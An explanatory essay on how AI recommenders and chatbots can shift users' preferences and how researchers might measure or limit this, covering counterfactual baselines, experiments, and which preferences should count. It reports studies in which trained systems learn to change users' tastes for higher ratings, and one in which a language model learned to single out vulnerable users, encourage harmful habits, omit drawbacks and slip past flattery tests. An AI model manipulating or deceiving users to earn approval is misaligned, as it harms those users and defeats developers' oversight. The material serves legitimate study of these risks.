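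The researchers also looked at films that had not appeared in another survey question before the member rated them. The correlation for these films was 0.75, although the agreement should have been weaker if reminders had produced it. These checks make it unlikely that the original question explains most of the accuracy. They do not rule out a small effect, because the researchers did not compare the ratings with those of similar people who had not been asked the question.

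Few people answer such questions. MovieLens displayed the question about three million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. Those who answered may think about their tastes more than other people do, which could make them harder or easier to influence.

Surveys are a particular problem for research on agreeable chatbots because they can weaken the effect being studied. If Mia has to rate the chatbot's honesty every evening, she may start to wonder why it never takes her friend's side. Her view of the quarrel might then soften, and the researcher would conclude that agreement does little harm. A study could reduce this risk by surveying half its participants every few days and the other half only at the beginning and end. If the frequently surveyed half ended up more critical of the chatbot, the extra surveys would probably be why.

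## Can a change caused by the system be told from a person's own?

To find out how much an AI system changed someone's judgment, a researcher needs to know what that person would have judged without it. If everyone in a longitudinal record used the system, the record does not contain this information, and adding more users or ratings will not supply it.

Suppose Ben uses a video app all year and rates his interest in documentaries at 60 in January and 40 in June. The fall of 20 points is the sum of a natural shift and an induced shift, but many different pairs of shifts add up to it:

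| June rating without the app | Natural shift | Induced shift | June rating with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | −10 | −10 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | −20 | 40 |
| 20 | −40 | +20 | 40 |

In the last row, his interest would have fallen twice as far without the app, though anyone looking at his ratings might blame the app for the fall. Weekly ratings would show the fall in more detail, but all four histories could produce the same weekly ratings.

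A record that began before Ben installed the app would help a little. If his rating had been steady for a year and started falling the week he installed it, it would be reasonable to suspect the app. But people often start using an app because something else in their lives has changed. A new baby might leave Ben with time only for short comedies, which would explain both the installation and the fall.

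### How a system can shift preferences by accident

A system can raise people's future ratings by giving them more of what they like, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. If its reward depends only on the ratings, the same rise in ratings earns the same reward either way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, a system can leave him alone, which he values at 10, or show him a conspiracy theory, which he values at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and believers value each further theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two rounds, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and showing him theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three rounds, the totals are 30 and 100. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead therefore scores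 highest by making Bob a believer, even if its developers only wanted him to be satisfied.

The researchers also prove a more general result about permanent changes. If people's average ratings after such a change can be higher than any they would give without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown that such an incentive can exist without affecting a system's behaviour, then start to affect it after a technical change. They simulated a news site where showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who liked the top article visited more often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. The researchers then added a selection process. They ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the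 worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased the shift only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues had built the effect on readers into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real news sites change people. It does show that the way developers choose between systems can increase the effect. A company that trains every version of its app on immediate clicks, but keeps whichever version performs best over a month, might increase the app's effect on its users in the same way.

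In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in chatbots. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved of such answers, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their personality. It encouraged them to give in to the temptation and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

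A developer looking at average behaviour would probably have missed this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

In that setting, the model mostly exploited wishes its users already had. Another setting came closer to changing what users wanted. Undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. Language models played all the users.

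Developers have since met a milder version of the problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predicted whether chatbot users would click thumbs up. The developers found these models unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. Training for clicks would have favoured wordy answers and flattery. The developers kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. This is better evidence that ratings can mislead training than that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences.

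### Predicting what people would have preferred

Nobody can observe what Ben would have liked without his app, but a model might be able to predict it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed doing this before a platform releases a new recommender:

1. The platform gathers records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
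2. A neural network learns to predict each person's next preferences from this history. It never observes preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule linking them to choices: the more someone values an item, the likelier they are to choose it.
3. The network simulates how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.
4. It also simulates how they would develop if people saw randomly selected items. The researchers treat this as an approximation of the natural shift.

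The researchers then compare how much people value the items they choose with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed naturally. If Ben's videos are worth 9 to him now but would have been worth 2 after six months of random recommendations, the gap is 7. To penalise such gaps, the researchers train a recommender to choose items that score well on all of people's current, initial and predicted natural preferences.

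They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table compares two recommenders that planned ahead, one trained only to increase engagement and the other with the penalty:

| Preferences used to value people's choices | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender pushed users towards a narrow range of tastes that made their choices more predictable. Users valued what they chose, though they would not have valued it before their tastes changed. The penalty prevented most of this shift and reduced engagement by about 30%. A recommender that did not plan ahead also pushed users towards the same tastes, but less strongly.

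A real platform would not know people's true preferences and would have to rely on the network's predictions. When the researchers used those predictions to score the engagement-only recommender by natural preferences, it got 2.05, compared with −1.09 with the true preferences. The penalised recommender still scored higher on the predictions, so the network may be more useful for comparing two recommenders than for measuring how much either one changes people.

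The choice of baseline is also debatable. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people with versions of themselves who knew every option and could choose freely. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but without the app Ben might ask his friends what to watch, and their suggestions would not be random. The network's predictions also depend on records from varied recommenders. If everyone in the data had used the same one, its predictions of how people respond to very different selections would be guesses.

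A more basic limitation is that the method defines "preference" as whatever explains someone's next choice, which the researchers acknowledge does not capture long-term preferences. If Ben would have developed a craving for gambling videos anyway, the method would treat that craving as part of the standard for judging the app.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for if it knew exactly how each of its actions would change a person. In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. His AI assistant could encourage him.

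To see how the answer depends on whose preferences count, suppose the assistant decides whether to encourage Derek in each of three months. In any month when it does, he lives as a poet and hates it. In any month when it does not, he gives up poetry and longs for it again. The Derek who longs for poetry values each month of it at 10, the Derek who is living as a poet values each one at −10, and both value other months at 0. The assistant's possible plans include these three:

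| Plan | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by current preferences | Judged by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Encourage him all three months | **30** | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two months, then stop | 20 | −20 | **20** |

Bold marks the best score in each column, and no other plan does better. If we judge by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should keep him writing throughout, although he is miserable. If we judge each month by his preferences at the time, it should never encourage him. If we judge every month by his final preferences, it should make him a poet for two months and then stop, so that his longing returns and he looks back fondly on a time he hated.

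Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | Flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or leave people unhappy in pursuit of an old goal |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and can still cause harm |
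| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence takes only one step |
| One set chosen as correct, such as fully informed preferences | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| All sets the person could come to have, which must agree that the system is no worse than doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

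Derek's case shows why the standard based on natural preferences can fail. Without the assistant, he would go on longing to be a poet, so every month is acceptable by that standard even though he is miserable.

The researchers liken ordinary training on human feedback to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Anyone who always treats the latest rating in a longitudinal record as the considered one is also judging by final preferences. If a chatbot has talked Ana into liking its advice, they will count her resulting approval as her considered preference.

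### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think the last standard in the table would usually tell a system to do nothing. Their "constructive alignment" proposal accepts that AI systems will influence people and tries to set limits. A system could try to improve people's well-being only if it met conditions such as these:

- It does not create too much conflict between people's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values.
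- People endorse the result when they look back on it.
- Their preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline.
- The system does not increase factual errors that affect what they want.
- When the system is unsure what people want, it keeps their options open.

Looking back at the end has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, since the system may have changed the person doing the endorsing. The limit on distance partly makes up for this by restricting how much the system can change that person.

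Kanwal and Tran measure the distance by comparing expected preferences with and without the system at each point in time. They limit both the gap at any one time and the total of all the gaps. Suppose a chatbot raises Mia's opinion of a policy by 4 points. If the effect disappears after a week, it adds 4 points to the total, but if it lasts for ten weeks, it adds 40. Changes that last therefore add the most to the total, including those that last because Mia heard a good argument.

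A gap calculated from users' average preferences would miss opposite shifts that cancel out, as when a chatbot reinforces what each user already thinks. Calculating the gap for each person would avoid this, but would require predicting what that person would have preferred without the system.

The proposal does not specify the baseline or the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, so a developer might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching.

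### Giving some people the system and others not

An experiment can provide the comparison that an ordinary record lacks. Suppose a researcher randomly gives the video app to half of a group of volunteers. Both halves start with an average interest in documentaries of 60. Six months later, the average is 40 among those with the app and 50 among the rest. The average natural shift is −10, the change in the group without the app. The average induced shift is also −10, the difference between the two groups after six months.

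We cannot tell from this how the app affected Ben. It may have lowered everyone's interest by 10 points, or lowered it by 30 for half the users and raised it by 10 for the others.

Such experiments are also hard to run. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points. Researchers must keep one group away from an app they may want, and from its rivals, for long enough for an effect to appear. Even then, people without the app may be influenced by it through friends who use it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

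The effect an experiment can measure depends on what its comparison group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI. It describes earlier studies of three to five weeks, most without a control group. In the one exception, the control group used AI and the internet as usual, so the comparison could show the effect of the assigned chatbot use but not the effect of having no AI.

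*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses the same four-week ChatGPT trial as Fang and colleagues, and reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so comparing the groups can show whether personal conversations change people more than other conversations do, but not how much using ChatGPT changes them.

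### Varying what people see

A company can instead give everyone the system and randomly vary part of what it does, as the MovieLens researchers did when they made only some films eligible for recommendation. This is much easier, because nobody has to give up the product and the company can keep the experiment running. It measures the effect of the part that varies, such as recommending a film or showing a prediction, but not the effect of having the system at all.

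Randomly varying a system's behavior over time could even show how it affects one person. Suppose a chatbot randomly chooses each week whether to challenge Mia's political opinions or agree with them. If she is consistently more certain of them after the weeks of agreement, the agreement is probably the cause.

But this works well only if the effect fades quickly. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study in which people used different versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, acknowledges that one version might affect how people see the next. Such a comparison can hide most of a lasting effect. If each week of agreement permanently added 2 points to Mia's certainty, she would be 20 points more certain after 20 weeks, ten of them with agreement. Yet her average rating in the weeks of agreement would typically be only about 1 point higher than in the other weeks, because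 ratings in the other weeks would also include the effects of earlier agreement.

### Taking a break before rating again

A researcher could also ask people to stop using the system for a month and then rate the same things again. This is easier than keeping people away from the start, and it shows which changes depend on continued use. Mia, for example, might calm down about her friend after a month without the chatbot that took her side.

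The result would be hard to interpret on its own, because her view might have softened that month anyway. A comparison group would help. Suppose people who use a chatbot end up rating a policy at 40, and people who don't use it rate the policy at 50. After a month in which neither group uses the chatbot, the ratings are 46 and 50. The chatbot had lowered ratings by 10 points, and 4 of those points remained after the break.

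Without the second group, a researcher would see only the rise from 40 to 46 and might conclude that 46 was people's own view. The break cannot reveal influence that has already become permanent, and some persuasion by chatbots has lasted for months.

### Having someone else ask

If an independent organisation collects the ratings, the system cannot affect them through its screens, its predictions or the wording of its questions. People may also feel freer to criticise a chatbot when it is not the one asking. If they rate its advice at 80 in the app and 65 in an outside survey, the way the app asks may explain the gap. To check, the organisation could randomly assign people to answer in the app or in the survey.

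This costs money, raises privacy concerns and will probably get fewer replies than a button in the app. It also doesn't correct for opinions the system has already changed, because people will express those opinions in the survey too.

The organisation would have to ask the same question throughout. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks as they used chatbots with different styles. One question was about "an AI chatbot" in general at the start, but about the person's own assigned chatbot in the weekly surveys. The researchers decided that the two versions did not measure the same thing, and left the starting answers out of one of their main models.

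Separate collection would also lose some of its value if the developer trained the system on the results. Training would then reward the system whenever people reported higher ratings to the outside organisation, and one way to raise those ratings would be to change the people.

### Limiting how far ahead a system plans

Limiting how far ahead the system plans is meant to reduce its incentive to influence people, whereas the other designs measure influence. If the system in Bob's example could plan only two rounds ahead, it would no longer benefit from turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The limit also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system considers.

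Limiting how far ahead a system plans can make other kinds of influence worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that later distrust. They say avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. A short limit may also prevent a system from doing useful things that take time, such as teaching a difficult subject.

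Developers also cannot be sure that a system is as short-sighted as they intended. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chose to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting always added half a point to the program's score in the current round but took a full point off in the next, so a program trying to maximize only its current score should have defected every time. In one set of runs with a standard learning method, three of five programs mostly cooperated instead. Each tended to repeat its last choice, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the round before too. Its score was higher because of that earlier choice, and it learned to associate cooperation with high scores.

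The researchers also tried moving programs between copies of the game, so that a program would not benefit from its own earlier choices. This largely solved the problem in their simplest tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

A researcher cannot learn from a limit on planning whether Ben's tastes have changed, or why. A developer who used such a limit would still need an experiment to find out whether it had worked.

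### Welcome influence

People often want to be influenced. They pay teachers to change what they believe, therapists to change how they react, and personal trainers to change what they feel like doing. A system that let all their preferences develop as they would have without it would be useless for these purposes.

Carroll and colleagues use this to show why a formula cannot settle the matter. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energised her, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the system that showed Bob conspiracy theories, but a rule based only on the ratings and how they change has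 to treat the two cases alike.

Diana's and Bob's cases differ in ways that the numbers don't measure. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. The theories are probably false, and the trainer's claims about the effects of exercise are probably true. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say developers should not generally try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

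Accuracy is a useful test, but it does not cover every case. A chatbot can mislead someone by mentioning only the true facts that favour one side. A music teacher can bring a pupil to love Bach without correcting a factual error. The teacher's influence is acceptable, probably because the pupil knows what the lessons are for, can disagree and can stop going. Someone whose feed gradually changes their taste in music may not know it is happening.

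Developers could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. A language learner might tell an app to get her interested in French films but to leave her politics alone. The framework in the 2024 paper has no direct way to express such wishes, and the paper suggests adding one. But people cannot always foresee what they will come to value, and an earlier conversation with the system may have led them to give permission.

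The smoker's natural course, without intervention, is to keep smoking for another twenty years. If a chatbot helped him lose the craving, an experiment would correctly show that the chatbot had induced the change, and a penalty for departing from his natural preferences would count against it. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing against no intervention is inadequate in cases such as addiction. The smoker might well say that his new preference was more his own than the craving, even though the chatbot had helped to cause it.
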